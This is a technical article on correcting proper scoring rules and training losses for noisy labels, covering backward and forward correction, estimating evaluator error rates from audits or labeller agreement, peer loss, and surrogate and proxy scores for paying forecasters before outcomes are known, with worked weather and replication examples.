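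The backward method replaces the loss on each record with *F*. Its average over the noise equals the clean loss, so with enough data the best-fitting parameters are those that clean labels would have given. On a finite dataset, though, the logarithmic version has a serious flaw. For a record labelled yes, the corrected loss is

[−(1 − a) log q + b log(1 − q)]/J,

and as *q* approaches 1 the second term falls without limit. A model large enough to memorise individual records can keep lowering its training loss by becoming ever more certain of the noisy labels. Under forward correction, the loss on such a record can't fall below −log(1 − b), which is 0.105 for this evaluator. The Brier version of backward correction is safer, since no record's loss can fall below −b/J after a yes or −a/J after a no.

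### More than two outcomes

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini and colleagues (2017) named the two corrections and wrote them for any number of classes. The error rates form a confusion matrix *T*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the evaluator returns *j* when the truth is *i*. Let **q** be the vector of reported probabilities and **s** the vector of clean penalties, one for each possible outcome. Forward correction scores Tᵀ**q**, the distribution of verdicts that **q** implies. Backward correction solves T**F** = **s** for the corrected penalties, giving **F** = T⁻¹**s**. For two outcomes, the determinant of *T* is (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = J, so inverting *T* introduces the division by *J*.

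Suppose a weather station always records rain and snow correctly, but records sleet as rain 20% of the time and as snow another 20%. A forecaster reports 50% rain, 30% sleet and 20% snow. Forward correction converts this to 56%, 18% and 26% and scores the result. Backward correction leaves the penalties for recorded rain and snow unchanged, and after recorded sleet it charges

[S(sleet) − 0.2 S(rain) − 0.2 S(snow)]/0.6.

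Under the logarithmic rule this is 1.24, compared with 1.20 with a clean label. The average penalty over the three ways the station can record sleet is again 1.20.

Both corrections fail if *T* has no inverse, and with several outcomes this can happen even when the evaluator is usually right. Suppose the station logs half of all sleet as rain and half as snow. If sleet is rare, nearly all the records are correct. But rain and snow are equally likely to be recorded on a day when sleet is certain, just as they are on a day with equal chances of rain and snow, so no score based on the records can distinguish the two forecasts.

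### Correcting with the wrong rates

In practice the organiser has estimates *a*′ and *b*′. With forward correction, the forecaster does best to choose *q* so that a′ + (1 − a′ − b′)q = r. With backward correction, she should report the average of the corrected label, (z − a′)/(1 − a′ − b′). Both give

q = (r − a′)/(1 − a′ − b′),

assuming that a′ + b′ is below 1. If this is less than 0 or greater than 1, the best report is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The table shows the best report when the true rates are 0.05 and 0.10.

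| True probability *p* | No correction | Half the true rates | True rates | Double the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.073 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.486 | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| 0.9 | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.937 | 0.99 | 1 |

Halving both rates in the correction still undoes part of the shift. Doubling them gives every forecaster who believes the probability is above 0.88 an incentive to report 1, and every forecaster who believes it is below 0.06 an incentive to report 0. The logarithmic rule normally deters such claims of certainty, but with backward correction the expected penalty for reporting 1 becomes minus infinity once the formula gives a value above 1. An organiser who is unsure of the rates should therefore prefer to set them a little low.

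For small mistakes in the estimates, the best report moves by roughly

[p(b′ − b) − (1 − p)(a′ − a)]/J.

Misestimating the false negative rate distorts reports most for likely events, while misestimating the false positive rate distorts them most for unlikely ones. Both distortions are larger when the evaluator is poor. If *J* (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.05, overestimating the false negative rate *b* by one percentage point moves the best report for an event with an even chance from 0.5 to 0.625.

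The error rates can also be right on average but wrong for a particular case. Liu and colleagues prove that surrogate scoring rules are strictly proper if, given the truth, the forecaster's information doesn't help predict the verdict. Suppose the gauge misses 10% of wet days overall but 30% of windy ones, and the forecaster knows that tomorrow will be windy. If she thinks rain is 90% likely, then *r* is 0.635, and a correction based on the 10% average makes 0.69 her best report.

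### Corrected scores in weather verification

Meteorologists arrived at the same formula by a different route. Ferro's error-corrected Brier score starts from the ordinary penalty and adds an adjustment:

(q − z)² + e[(q − z)² − (q − 1 + z)²]/J,

where *e* is *b* after a yes and *a* after a no. After a yes, the two squares are S(q, 1) and S(q, 0), and the expression simplifies to [(1 − a)S(q, 1) − bS(q, 0)]/J, which is the backward rule. Ferro's examples include forecasts of tornadoes and of ice forming on aircraft, where the record depends on somebody having seen the event. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* adjusts a test of forecast skill for the same two kinds of record, and takes its error rates from gold-standard data or expert opinion.

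When the forecast is for a quantity, the correction can be a simple subtraction. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the instrument adds an independent normal error with variance ω². Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, restate Ferro's version of the logarithmic score, which subtracts ω² from the squared error before dividing it by 2σ². They also propose replacing the penalty that the true value would give with its expected value given the observation, which requires knowing the distribution of the truth as well as that of the instrument's error. They prove that this score has the same mean as Ferro's and that its variance is never larger.

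That proof averages over the assumed distribution of the truth, so it doesn't cover a forecaster who knows more than the distribution does. Suppose the organiser assumes that it rains on 30% of days and uses the evaluator with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10. The organiser then calculates an 89% chance that it really rained after a yes, and a 4% chance after a no. A forecaster with good reason to believe that rain is 90% likely expects these to average 0.73, so her best report is 0.73. The alternative reduces the effect of luck on scores by pulling everyone's best report towards the base rate, which makes it a poor choice for rewarding people with private information. Backward correction uses only the error rates, so it works for any *p*.

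A recent application shows how important it is that the forecast be unrelated to the errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI weather models with the IFS, the physics-based forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It scores them against two candidates for the truth, ERA5 (a reconstruction of past weather) and HRES-fc0 (the starting state of the Centre's high-resolution forecasts). For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking temperatures and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models clearly won when scored against HRES-fc0. When scored against ERA5, they were nearly level with the IFS at moderate thresholds and behind it at the highest ones.

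Wessel and colleagues treated each dataset in turn as the truth and the other as a noisy record of it. They couldn't use Ferro's score unchanged, because the datasets disagree most when the temperature is close to the threshold, which can partly be predicted from the forecast. So they sorted forecasts into ten bins by reported probability and estimated separate error rates for each bin. This keeps the score unbiased but makes it improper, because a forecaster's report now determines which error rates the score assumes. Suppose the score assumes *b* = 0.10 for reports of 0.9 or more and *b* = 0.15 for reports between 0.8 and 0.9, while the evaluator's actual rate on her question is 0.10 and *a* is 0.05 throughout. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 then has an expected penalty of 0.090 if she reports 0.9, but 0.046 if she reports 0.89. The impropriety matters less for comparing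 existing forecasts than it would for paying people or training a model.

The corrected scores put the AI models ahead whichever dataset was treated as the truth, and Wessel and colleagues take this as strong support for their conclusion. But when ERA5 is the truth, scores corrected from HRES-fc0 should be close to the raw scores against ERA5, which don't show a consistent AI advantage, so the correction seems to be missing something. Part of the gap may come from the most extreme thresholds, where *J* falls below 0.05 and Wessel and colleagues warn that the estimates are unreliable. Another possible cause is that the AI models learned from HRES-fc0 and so predict its differences from ERA5 in more detail than ten bins can capture. Wessel and colleagues' comparison with 5,778 weather stations is better evidence, since neither AI model was trained directly on the station records. In that comparison,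 the AI models improved on the IFS's Brier score for record heat by 7% to 19%.

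## How can error rates be learned, and what is possible without them?

Both corrections need values for *a* and *b*. The direct way to estimate them is to draw a random sample of questions, establish the truth about each by a more reliable method, and count the evaluator's mistakes separately for true and false cases. Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, warn that errors in these estimates can affect a trained model unpredictably. The effect of such errors on a corrected forecast is easier to calculate.

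### Checking a sample

Suppose an organiser checks 400 days, 120 wet and 280 dry, for the evaluator with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10. The standard error is about 0.013 for her estimate of *a* and 0.027 for her estimate of *b*. By the earlier formula for small mistakes in the rates, the best report then has a standard error of roughly

√[p² b(1 − b)/n₁ + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/n₀]/J,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false cases she checked. This is 0.018 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.029 at *p* = 0.9, which is good enough for most purposes.

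If her evaluator instead had *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, *J* would be only 0.1. The same 400 checks would leave a standard error of about 0.27 at *p* = 0.5, and she would need about 92,000 checks to reduce it to 0.018. In about 3% of audits of 400 checks, her estimate of *J* would be negative, and she would treat a yes as evidence of a dry day. She would do better to score the forecasters on the 400 checked days alone. Even if she knew the error rates exactly, she would need corrected scores on about 40,000 even-chance questions to match the precision of clean scores on 400.

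An audit that starts from the verdicts needs an extra step. If it rains on 30% of days, the better evaluator says yes on 30.5% of them, and the organiser will find that 11.5% of its yeses and 4.3% of its noes are wrong. To get *a* from these figures, she divides the wrong yeses (3.5% of all days) by all the dry days (70%), which gives 0.05. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that the two pairs of rates carry equivalent information. She has to check some noes too, because she can't learn from the yeses alone how many wet days the evaluator missed. She also has to repeat the audit if the evaluator is marking a model in training, because the model's answers keep changing.

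### Learning from agreement

Sometimes nobody can establish the truth, but several people have labelled each question. Suppose three labellers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed. Let *m* be the base rate, the share of questions whose true answer is yes. The chances that one labeller says yes, that two particular labellers both do, and that all three do are

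c₁ = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a
c₂ = m(1 − b)² + (1 − m)a²
c₃ = m(1 − b)³ + (1 − m)a³.

With *m* = 0.3, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, these are 0.305, 0.245 and 0.219. The organiser can estimate all three by counting votes, which leaves her with three equations in three unknowns. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, solve such equations numerically for any number of classes, but the yes/no case has a solution by hand. The values 1 − b and *a* are the two roots of x² − sx + t = 0, where

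s = (c₃ − c₁c₂)/(c₂ − c₁²)
t = sc₁ − c₂.

With unrounded vote rates, *s* is 0.95 and *t* is 0.045, so the roots are 0.90 and 0.05. Taking 1 − b = 0.90 and a = 0.05 recovers the true rates, and the first equation then gives m = 0.3.

But the algebra doesn't determine which root is which. Taking 1 − *b* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.90 gives *b* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.7, and this mirror solution predicts the same votes. In it, most days are wet and the labellers are nearly always wrong. More labellers don't help, because swapping the roots only swaps the two terms in each equation, however many votes the equation covers. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, call this label switching and treat it as a minor problem, since one extra constraint removes it.

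Scoring requires a correct constraint for choosing between the true and mirror rates. If an organiser corrects with the mirror rates, the best report becomes 1 − *p*, so a forecaster who thinks rain is 90% likely should report 0.1. Knowing that the labellers beat chance, meaning that *J* is positive, is enough to choose the true rates. Knowing that dry days outnumber wet ones is also enough, though the more common outcome can't be used this way when *m* is exactly one half. A few trusted labels would also identify the true rates, because 89% of yes votes are correct under the true rates and only 11% are under the mirror rates.

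Two labellers are not enough to learn the error rates when the base rate is unknown. Liu, Cheng and Zhang give an example in which their two candidate solutions predict almost the same votes from two labellers: *m* = 0.7 with both error rates at 0.2, and *m* = 0.8 with *a* = 0.07 and *b* = 0.242. A third labeller distinguishes them, because all three say yes on 36.1% of questions under the first solution and 34.8% under the second. An organiser who already knows the base rate, say from climate records, needs only two labellers who beat chance, since c₂ − c₁² equals m(1 − m)J² and she can solve for *J*.

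Agreement stops being useful when that expression is close to zero. For three labellers with *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 and a base rate of 0.3, it is only 0.0021. With 10,000 questions the standard error is about 0.0014, so the organiser can barely tell these labellers from people tossing coins.

With more than two classes, the number of labels each item needs depends on what is assumed about the confusion matrix. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three are enough for any number of classes if the matrix has an inverse. Nguyen and colleagues object that this condition is hard to interpret and harder to meet as the number of classes grows. Without it, they find that *C* classes need 2*C* − 1 labels per item, or 1,999 per picture for WebVision, an image collection with 1,000 classes. But a backward correction requires the inverse anyway, so three labels per item are enough to learn the rates for it.

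### When labellers share mistakes

Under these equations, all agreement beyond chance counts as evidence of accuracy. Suppose the three labellers all copy their answers from one source with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10. Then c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all 0.305, and the equations return *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, as if the labellers made no errors.

Partial copying is harder to notice. If they copy on a random half of the questions and work independently on the rest, the estimated rates are 0.025 and 0.046, about half the true ones, so a correction based on the estimates undoes only part of the shift. The error can't be detected from the fit, because a model with three equations and three unknowns matches the votes exactly. A fourth labeller could provide a check, but here the independent model predicts four yeses on 25.0% of questions, almost the same as the actual 25.1%.

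Even labellers who don't copy each other can have this problem, because mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for everybody. Liu, Cheng and Zhang expect that adding too many model-generated labels will break the independence condition, which is an obvious worry for panels of language-model judges. A trusted sample measures each labeller's error rates correctly even when the mistakes are shared, so a small one is worth collecting as a check on the agreement method.

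### One label per item

Most datasets have a single label for each item, so the labels alone don't determine the error rates. A 70% chance of a yes label could mean that the true answer is certainly yes and *b* = 0.3, or that *p* = 0.7, *b* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.233.

One way to estimate the error rates is to find *anchor points*, items that almost certainly belong to a known class. The acceptance probability is 1 − *b* where *p* = 1 and *a* where *p* = 0, so an engineer can fit a model to the noisy labels and read the rates off its highest and lowest outputs. But if the highest *p* in her data is 0.95 instead of 1, she will estimate *b* as 0.143 when it is 0.10. Zhu and colleagues add that the method needs an accurate model of the noisy labels and that the number of anchor points limits its precision.

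Even without anchor points, the model's outputs bound the error rates, provided the errors are random and *J* is positive. Since *r* can't fall below *a* or rise above 1 − *b*, if a well-fitted model's outputs range from 0.08 to 0.85, then *a* is at most 0.08 and *b* is at most 0.15. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability between 0.46 and 0.59, which may be precise enough for the engineer.

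Zhu and colleagues get the three labels they need for each item by combining its own label with those of its two nearest neighbours, as measured by a neural network's internal features. They then treat all three as labels of the same item, which works to the extent that the neighbours belong to the same class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they found that this was true for 99.99% of triples when the network had learned from clean labels, 88–89% when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and 78–80% when 40% were. Neighbours from different classes disagree more often than labelling errors alone would explain, which tends to make the estimated error rates too high.

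The estimates were still useful. Zhu and colleagues paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images and trained classifiers on the result. Ordinary training reached 83.5% accuracy, forward correction with rates from the older anchor-point approach reached 86.8%, and forward correction with the new rates reached 90.6%. (These are the best figures from any point in training, which flatters every method.)

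Liu, Cheng and Zhang show that features of the item can replace the missing votes if they are informative and independent of each other given the true answer. For a yes/no question, two such features and one noisy label are enough. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) extends the approach to items with several labels each, using the correlations among classes. For example, a noisy "boat" label is evidence about whether "sea" is correct. The mirror ambiguity remains, so using these methods also requires knowing which way round the labels go.

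### Why a loss can't ignore the rates

Olmin and Lindsten (2022) show in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that no loss that works without the error rates can be strictly proper. They call a loss robust if whatever minimises its expected value on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones.

To prove this, suppose a loss is both robust and strictly proper. On clean labels, *p* is the only minimiser because the loss is strictly proper, so *p* is also a minimiser on noisy labels because the loss is robust. But strict properness also means that *r* is the only minimiser on noisy labels. Hence *p* = *r*, which is false whenever the noise changes the probability.

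Backward correction doesn't contradict this, because it isn't robust in that sense. It has particular values of *a* and *b* built in, and on clean labels it would make (p − a)/J the best report.

Robust losses do exist. The absolute error |q − y| is one, provided the two error rates are equal. Its penalties after a yes and a no always add up to 1, so if an honest label would give an expected penalty of *L*, a label with flip rate *e* gives

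(1 − e)L + e(1 − L) = e + (1 − 2e)L.

Whatever minimises *L* also minimises this for any *e* below one half. But under absolute error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best to report 1. The noise doesn't change the best report because that depends only on which side of one half the probability lies, and equal flip rates below one half don't change the side. Olmin and Lindsten prove that losses with this constant-sum property can't be relied on to produce *calibrated* models, in which events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

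Engineers also use robust losses to try to stop large networks from memorising wrong labels. Olmin and Lindsten tested this on handwritten digits with up to half the labels corrupted. Networks trained with the logarithmic loss memorised nearly all the labels and became less accurate on clean test images, while networks trained with the absolute error kept their accuracy. Olmin and Lindsten then repeated the absolute-error training, starting from the weights of the networks that had memorised the labels. These networks stayed overfitted and reached a lower training loss than the ones started from random weights. The apparent protection therefore came from the optimiser getting stuck before it found the better fit to the training labels, an effect that the theory of robust losses doesn't cover.

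### Peer loss

The absolute error needs equal error rates. Liu and Guo wanted a loss that works with unequal rates without needing their values, and they took the idea from peer prediction. Peer loss starts from an ordinary penalty *S*(*q*, *z*) for a prediction *q* and a noisy label *z*.

1. Compare the model's prediction for an item with that item's own label.
2. Draw two other items at random, and compare the prediction for one with the label of the other.
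3. Subtract the second penalty from the first.

The mismatched pair measures how well the predictions would fit the labels by chance. A model that predicts "dry" every day matches most labels, but it matches labels from other days just as often, so its expected peer loss is zero.

To see what happens to the noise, write D(q) = S(q, 1) − S(q, 0), so that S(q, z) = S(q, 0) + zD(q). The S(q, 0) terms cancel on average, and the expected peer loss is

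E[zD(q)] − E[z]E[D(q)],

the covariance between the label and D(q). If errors are random, the average label is a + Jy once the truth *y* is fixed. The constant *a* adds nothing to a covariance, so the expected peer loss on noisy labels is *J* times its value on clean labels. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't move the minimum. The engineer therefore needs to know only that *J* is positive, the same fact that rules out the mirror solution. If *J* were negative, she would be training the worst classifier available.

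For a classifier that answers yes or no and pays 1 for each mismatch, the expected peer loss is

−2J m(1 − m)(1 − R₀ − R₁),

where R₀ is the share of false cases it accepts and R₁ the share of true cases it rejects. Minimising this means minimising R₀ + R₁. The overall error rate is (1 − m)R₀ + mR₁, so the two goals coincide when half the cases are true. Otherwise they can come apart, because the classifier with the best peer loss says yes whenever *p* exceeds *m*. If it rains on 30% of days, it predicts rain on a day with a 40% chance. Liu and Guo prove that the extra error is at most |2m − 1|, but that is 0.4 here and not very reassuring.

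They suggest balancing the dataset. This makes the guarantee apply to the balanced data, but R₀ and R₁ don't depend on the mix of classes, so the same classifier wins as before. Their other remedy multiplies the subtracted penalty by a weight, whose ideal value simplifies to

(b − a)/(1 − 2c₁),

with c₁ the overall share of yes labels. For the evaluator with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, at a base rate of 0.3, this is 0.128. The engineer can count c₁, but she is back to needing something about the error rates, if only the difference between them. Liu and Guo instead chose the weight by performance on held-out noisy labels. This is workable, but it favours the classifier that best predicts the labels, which may not be the one that best predicts the truth.

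In their experiments, peer loss often beat backward correction, even though they gave backward correction the true error rates. On Splice, a set of DNA sequences, with balanced classes and 40% of labels flipped in each direction, accuracy was 81.9% with peer loss, 75.4% with backward correction and 62.6% with ordinary training. On an unbalanced image dataset with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4, however, peer loss reached only 67.2%, compared with 75.5% for backward correction. In all these tests they flipped the labels at random, as the theory requires.

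These results are about classification, and peer loss doesn't recover probabilities. When it is built from the Brier rule, D(q) = 1 − 2q, so the expected peer loss is −2J times the covariance between the prediction and the truth. The model minimises it by outputting 1 wherever *p* is above *m* and 0 wherever it is below. The subtraction that removes the noise also removes the q² term, which rewarded a forecaster for reporting 0.7 rather than 1. Liu and Guo show that peer loss keeps a network's decision boundary sharp when the labels are noisy, but this loss produces a sharp boundary even where the truth is uncertain.

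Someone who needs probabilities but doesn't yet know the error rates should therefore fit the noisy labels with an ordinary strictly proper rule. Once she learns the rates from an audit or a third labeller, she can convert the model's output from *r* to *p*. She couldn't do this with a model that has learned to answer only 0 or 1.

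## Can forecasts be scored against other people's forecasts?

Sometimes an organiser has to pay forecasters before anyone knows the outcome, and for some questions nobody will ever know it. She may want forecasts this month of whether a treaty will survive until 2040, or whether a published experiment would give the same result if repeated. She can then score a forecast only against other people's forecasts. Liu and colleagues show that this is enough under certain conditions. The organiser treats another person's forecast as a noisy label, estimates its error rates from how often forecasters agree, and applies backward correction.

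### Turning a forecast into a reference answer

Suppose the organiser wants to score a forecaster called Ann.

1. She gives each question to at least three people, who report probabilities.
2. She turns each report into a yes or a no with a weighted coin toss, so that a report of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time.
3. For each of Ann's forecasts, she picks at random one of the other people who answered the question. That person's yes or no is the reference answer.
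4. She counts how often one, two and three of the other forecasters come out as yes across all the questions, and solves for the reference's error rates.
5. She scores Ann's forecast against the reference using backward correction with those rates. If the estimated *J* is too close to zero, she pays nothing.

Ann's own reports play no part in steps 3 and 4, so she can't influence either the reference or its estimated error rates.

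Suppose the true answer is yes on 30% of questions. Each forecaster privately sees a clue that points to yes 80% of the time when the answer is yes and 10% of the time when it is no. An honest forecaster reports 0.77 if her clue points to yes and 0.09 if it points to no. The coin toss that turns her report into a yes or no adds more errors, because a report of 0.77 becomes a no 23% of the time even when the clue was right. The reference therefore has *a* = 0.16 and *b* = 0.36, which gives a *J* of 0.48, compared with 0.7 for the clues themselves.

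The organiser can't see any of this directly. But she can see that a given forecaster comes out as yes on 30.0% of questions, a given pair both do on 13.9%, and a given trio all do on 8.0%. From these figures she can calculate the error rates, using the equations for learning from agreement. If Ann reports 0.77, her corrected Brier penalty is −0.36 when the reference is yes and 0.78 when it is no. Ann expects the reference to be yes 53% of the time, so her average penalty is about 0.175, the same as if the organiser had scored her against the truth.

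### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that honesty is Ann's best strategy whatever the other forecasters do, as long as each person uses the same strategy on every question. Many peer-prediction schemes guarantee only that honesty is best when the other forecasters are honest too. With unlimited questions and forecasters, Ann's expected score also equals the one the underlying proper rule would give her against the true outcome.

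Suppose everyone except Ann reports 1 − *p* instead of *p* on every question. The votes look the same as they would if everyone were honest and yes were the usual answer. An organiser who knows that fewer than half of the true answers are yes can rule out that second explanation. She finds that *J* is −0.48 and corrects for it, so Ann still does best by reporting honestly. It would not be safe to assume that the forecasters beat chance, because people paid for their reports might have a reason to invert them.

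If the others all report 1 on every question, their reports contain no information. The scheme then gives Ann a score of zero whatever she reports, so honesty earns her the same score as any other strategy.

The requirement that people use one strategy throughout is harder to remove. If the others are honest about economics but invert their reports on a smaller set of election questions, the estimated error rates describe a mixture of the two. Ann can then gain by inverting her election forecasts too, if she knows what they are doing. Liu and Chen prove that no scheme based only on reports can make honesty strictly best against every such pattern. Suppose the other people's reports are fixed and Ann must answer yes or no. For honesty to be strictly best, the answer that matches what she privately saw must earn her more. But the organiser receives only the reports, so the payment for each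 answer is the same whichever she saw, and yes can't earn more than no in one case and less in the other.

The guarantee also requires more conditions when the number of questions is limited. Liu and Chen's earlier preprint, which covers yes/no answers as well as probabilities, claims that honesty is strictly best with enough questions and forecasters if the scoring rule meets smoothness and curvature conditions. The journal article by Liu and colleagues makes a narrower claim, which requires a bounded scoring rule (excluding the ordinary logarithmic rule) and a fixed list of allowed reports, such as whole percentages.

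Their argument for this works only if the error in the expected score is smaller than the expected loss from the smallest possible lie. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.78 instead of 0.77 loses only 0.0001 in expectation, so the proof could require an enormous number of questions. In practice, approximate honesty is probably good enough. If the organiser estimates *b* two percentage points too high in the example, Ann's best report moves from 0.77 to 0.81. But she usually won't know which way the estimate is wrong, so she has little reason to change her report.

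### Where the assumptions fail

The organiser pools questions to estimate the error rates, so forecasts must relate to the truth in the same way on every question. This is plausible for studies from one journal in one year, but less so for a tournament that mixes elections, oil prices and ceasefires, because people may be much better at forecasting some of these than others. The wording also matters, because changing "Will the minister resign?" to "Will the minister stay?" swaps the false positives and the false negatives.

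The most doubtful assumption is that forecasters' information is independent given the true outcome. Forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes. Suppose a public poll shows a candidate far behind, and every forecaster except Ann reports about a 0.1 probability that the candidate will win. Ann has seen a reliable private count and believes the probability is 0.8. She also knows about the poll, so she expects the reference to be "yes" only 10% of the time, and with the error rates from the earlier example, her best report is zero.

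For Ann, reporting 0.8 would beat reporting zero by 0.64 on average if she were scored against the truth, but it loses by 0.83 when she is scored against the other forecasters. The scheme therefore rewards her for withholding the forecast the organiser most needs. Liu and colleagues accept that no scheme can guarantee honesty without access to the truth if forecasters have side information that lets them coordinate.

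The base-rate assumption is usually easier to satisfy, since an organiser often knows whether more of her questions will resolve to yes or to no. It becomes risky when the split is nearly even.

### Scoring against an unbiased stand-in

In *proxy scoring rules*, which Witkowski and others proposed in 2017, the organiser replaces the outcome in an ordinary proper rule with a stand-in. The stand-in can be any number between 0 and 1, but it has to be unbiased, meaning that it equals the true probability on average.

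Suppose Ann believes the probability is 0.7. Under the Brier rule, her expected penalties are:

| Stand-in, each value equally likely | Average | Reporting 0.6 | Reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The reason is that, for a stand-in *u* with mean *μ*, the expected penalty is

E[(q − u)²] = (q − μ)² + Var(u).

Ann can't change the variance, so her best report is *μ*. Random error in the stand-in doesn't affect her incentive, but bias shifts her best report by the same amount.

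Under the Brier rule, surrogate scoring amounts to replacing the biased label z with the corrected label (z − a)/J, which is unbiased because it equals *p* on average.

Without a correction, the organiser has to find an unbiased stand-in somewhere else. Witkowski and others recommend the *extremised mean*. If the average forecast is *v*, this is

v²/(v² + (1 − v)²),

which turns an average of 0.7 into 0.84. It is meant to offset the tendency of averages to lie too close to one half. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, mention evidence that the extremised mean is close to unbiased in practice.

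But the stand-in can be close to unbiased across all questions and still be biased given what Ann knows. In the example with private clues, a large crowd's average forecast is 0.64 when the answer is yes and 0.16 when it is no, and extremising changes these to 0.75 and 0.03. Over all questions the extremised forecast averages 0.25, not far from the base rate of 0.30. If Ann's clue points to yes, however, she believes the probability is 0.77 but expects the stand-in to average 0.59, so her best report is 0.59. Surrogate scoring would make 0.77 her best report again. A proxy rule, though, can score a single question and needs no estimate of error rates, so it may still be the better choice when data is scarce.

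### Tests on questions with known answers

Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 datasets with known outcomes. Seven came from two forecasting tournaments, the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and had between 79 and 3,086 forecasters each. The other seven came from studies at MIT, where 20 to 51 people answered questions on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. Liu and colleagues scored each person without using the outcomes, then compared the result with the person's true score.

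The correlation was above 0.8 on nine of the 14 datasets under all three scoring rules tested. Of the forecasters whom surrogate scoring placed in the top 10%, 40% were really in the top 10% by Brier score, four times what random selection would give. The results were weaker with only four or five forecasts per question. Surrogate scores still had a correlation above 0.5 on at least half the datasets, but proxy scores reached 0.8 on more datasets than surrogate scores did under the Brier and logarithmic rules.

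Surrogate scores also made forecasters look better than they were. When the true penalty rose by 1, the surrogate penalty rose by only 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the scoring rule. This could be because a forecaster often escapes a penalty when her reference makes the same mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores by about 1.25, which wouldn't change anyone's incentives. These figures come from averages of forecasters with similar true scores, so they don't show how far an individual's score might be off.

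Liu and Chen had earlier compared the estimated error rates with the true ones on the MIT data. The table shows four of their seven datasets, with *J* calculated from their figures.

| Questions | True *a*, *b* | True *J* | Estimated *a*, *b* | Estimated *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals (second of three sets) | 0.22, 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.45 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.31, 0.35 | 0.34 |
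| Skin lesions | 0.43, 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29, 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Art prices (first of two sets) | 0.67, 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.59, 0.23 | 0.18 |

The method found the exact rates for this set of state capitals, and it correctly detected that people usually said yes about artworks when the answer was no. Liu and Chen also say that it worked reasonably well for general knowledge. That seems too favorable, because the reference answers there were barely better than chance and the method's estimates made them look much more reliable. With the estimated rates, someone who is 90% sure of a yes does best by reporting 0.57, and someone who is 10% sure by reporting 0.43.

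These tests show how well surrogate scores measure accuracy. Both tournaments awarded prizes using scores based on the true outcomes, so the tests don't show how forecasters would behave if surrogate scores determined their pay, or whether they would understand the scheme, trust it or try to game it.

### Using peer scores to weight forecasts

Peer scores can also help to combine forecasts. A plain average gives everyone the same weight, but an organiser who knew which forecasters were most accurate could rely on them more. Wang and colleagues ranked forecasters by their peer scores and, for each question, averaged only the best-ranked ones who had answered it. The number they kept was 10% of all the forecasters in the dataset or ten people, whichever was larger. They used 14 datasets from the same three projects.

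The table gives average Brier scores calculated from their results. They use Brier's original scale, which doubles the penalties, so always reporting 0.5 scores 0.5. The extremised rows use a different formula from the one above, but it also pushes the combined forecast away from one half.

| Method | Seven tournament datasets | Seven MIT datasets | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, plain average | 0.169 | 0.410 | 0.290 |
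| Top forecasters by surrogate score, plain average | 0.118 | 0.332 | 0.225 |
| Everyone, extremised | 0.108 | 0.526 | 0.317 |
| Top forecasters by surrogate score, extremised | 0.101 | 0.413 | 0.257 |

Selecting forecasters by surrogate score clearly improved on the plain average. In the tournaments, extremising everybody's forecasts did slightly better than selection, and it needs no peer scores. But extremising did badly on the MIT questions, where the crowd was often wrong and extremising made those errors more confident. Selection helped on both kinds of data, so an organiser can use it without knowing in advance how good her crowd is.

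Selection can still fail when most people are wrong. On one set of questions about state capitals, selection cut the Brier score from 0.347 to 0.116. On the set about art prices in the earlier table, it raised the score from 0.473 to 0.522, which is worse than reporting 0.5 every time. The true *J* for that set was only 0.07, so agreement with other people was weak evidence of being right.

Wang and colleagues also tried proxy scores and three methods that reward correlation between people's answers. With the plain average, all five methods gave overall scores between 0.221 and 0.230, and none was consistently better. An organiser who only wants to find good forecasters can therefore use whichever is easiest to calculate. The differences in their incentive guarantees matter more when forecasters are paid by their scores.

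### Paying before anyone repeats the study

One of the main uses Liu and colleagues have in mind is predicting whether published studies will replicate. If nobody attempts to repeat a study, there is no outcome to score a forecast against. Replication Markets, a forecasting project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to pay forecasters before most of the studies could be repeated.

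Studies from the same journal and year fit the assumption of similar questions fairly well. The organiser also needs to know whether most of them would replicate, which is difficult if the share is close to half. Suppose 52% would replicate and she knows it is a majority, but sampling error makes her estimate 48%. She then chooses the mirror solution, which puts the share at 52% but rewards inverted reports.

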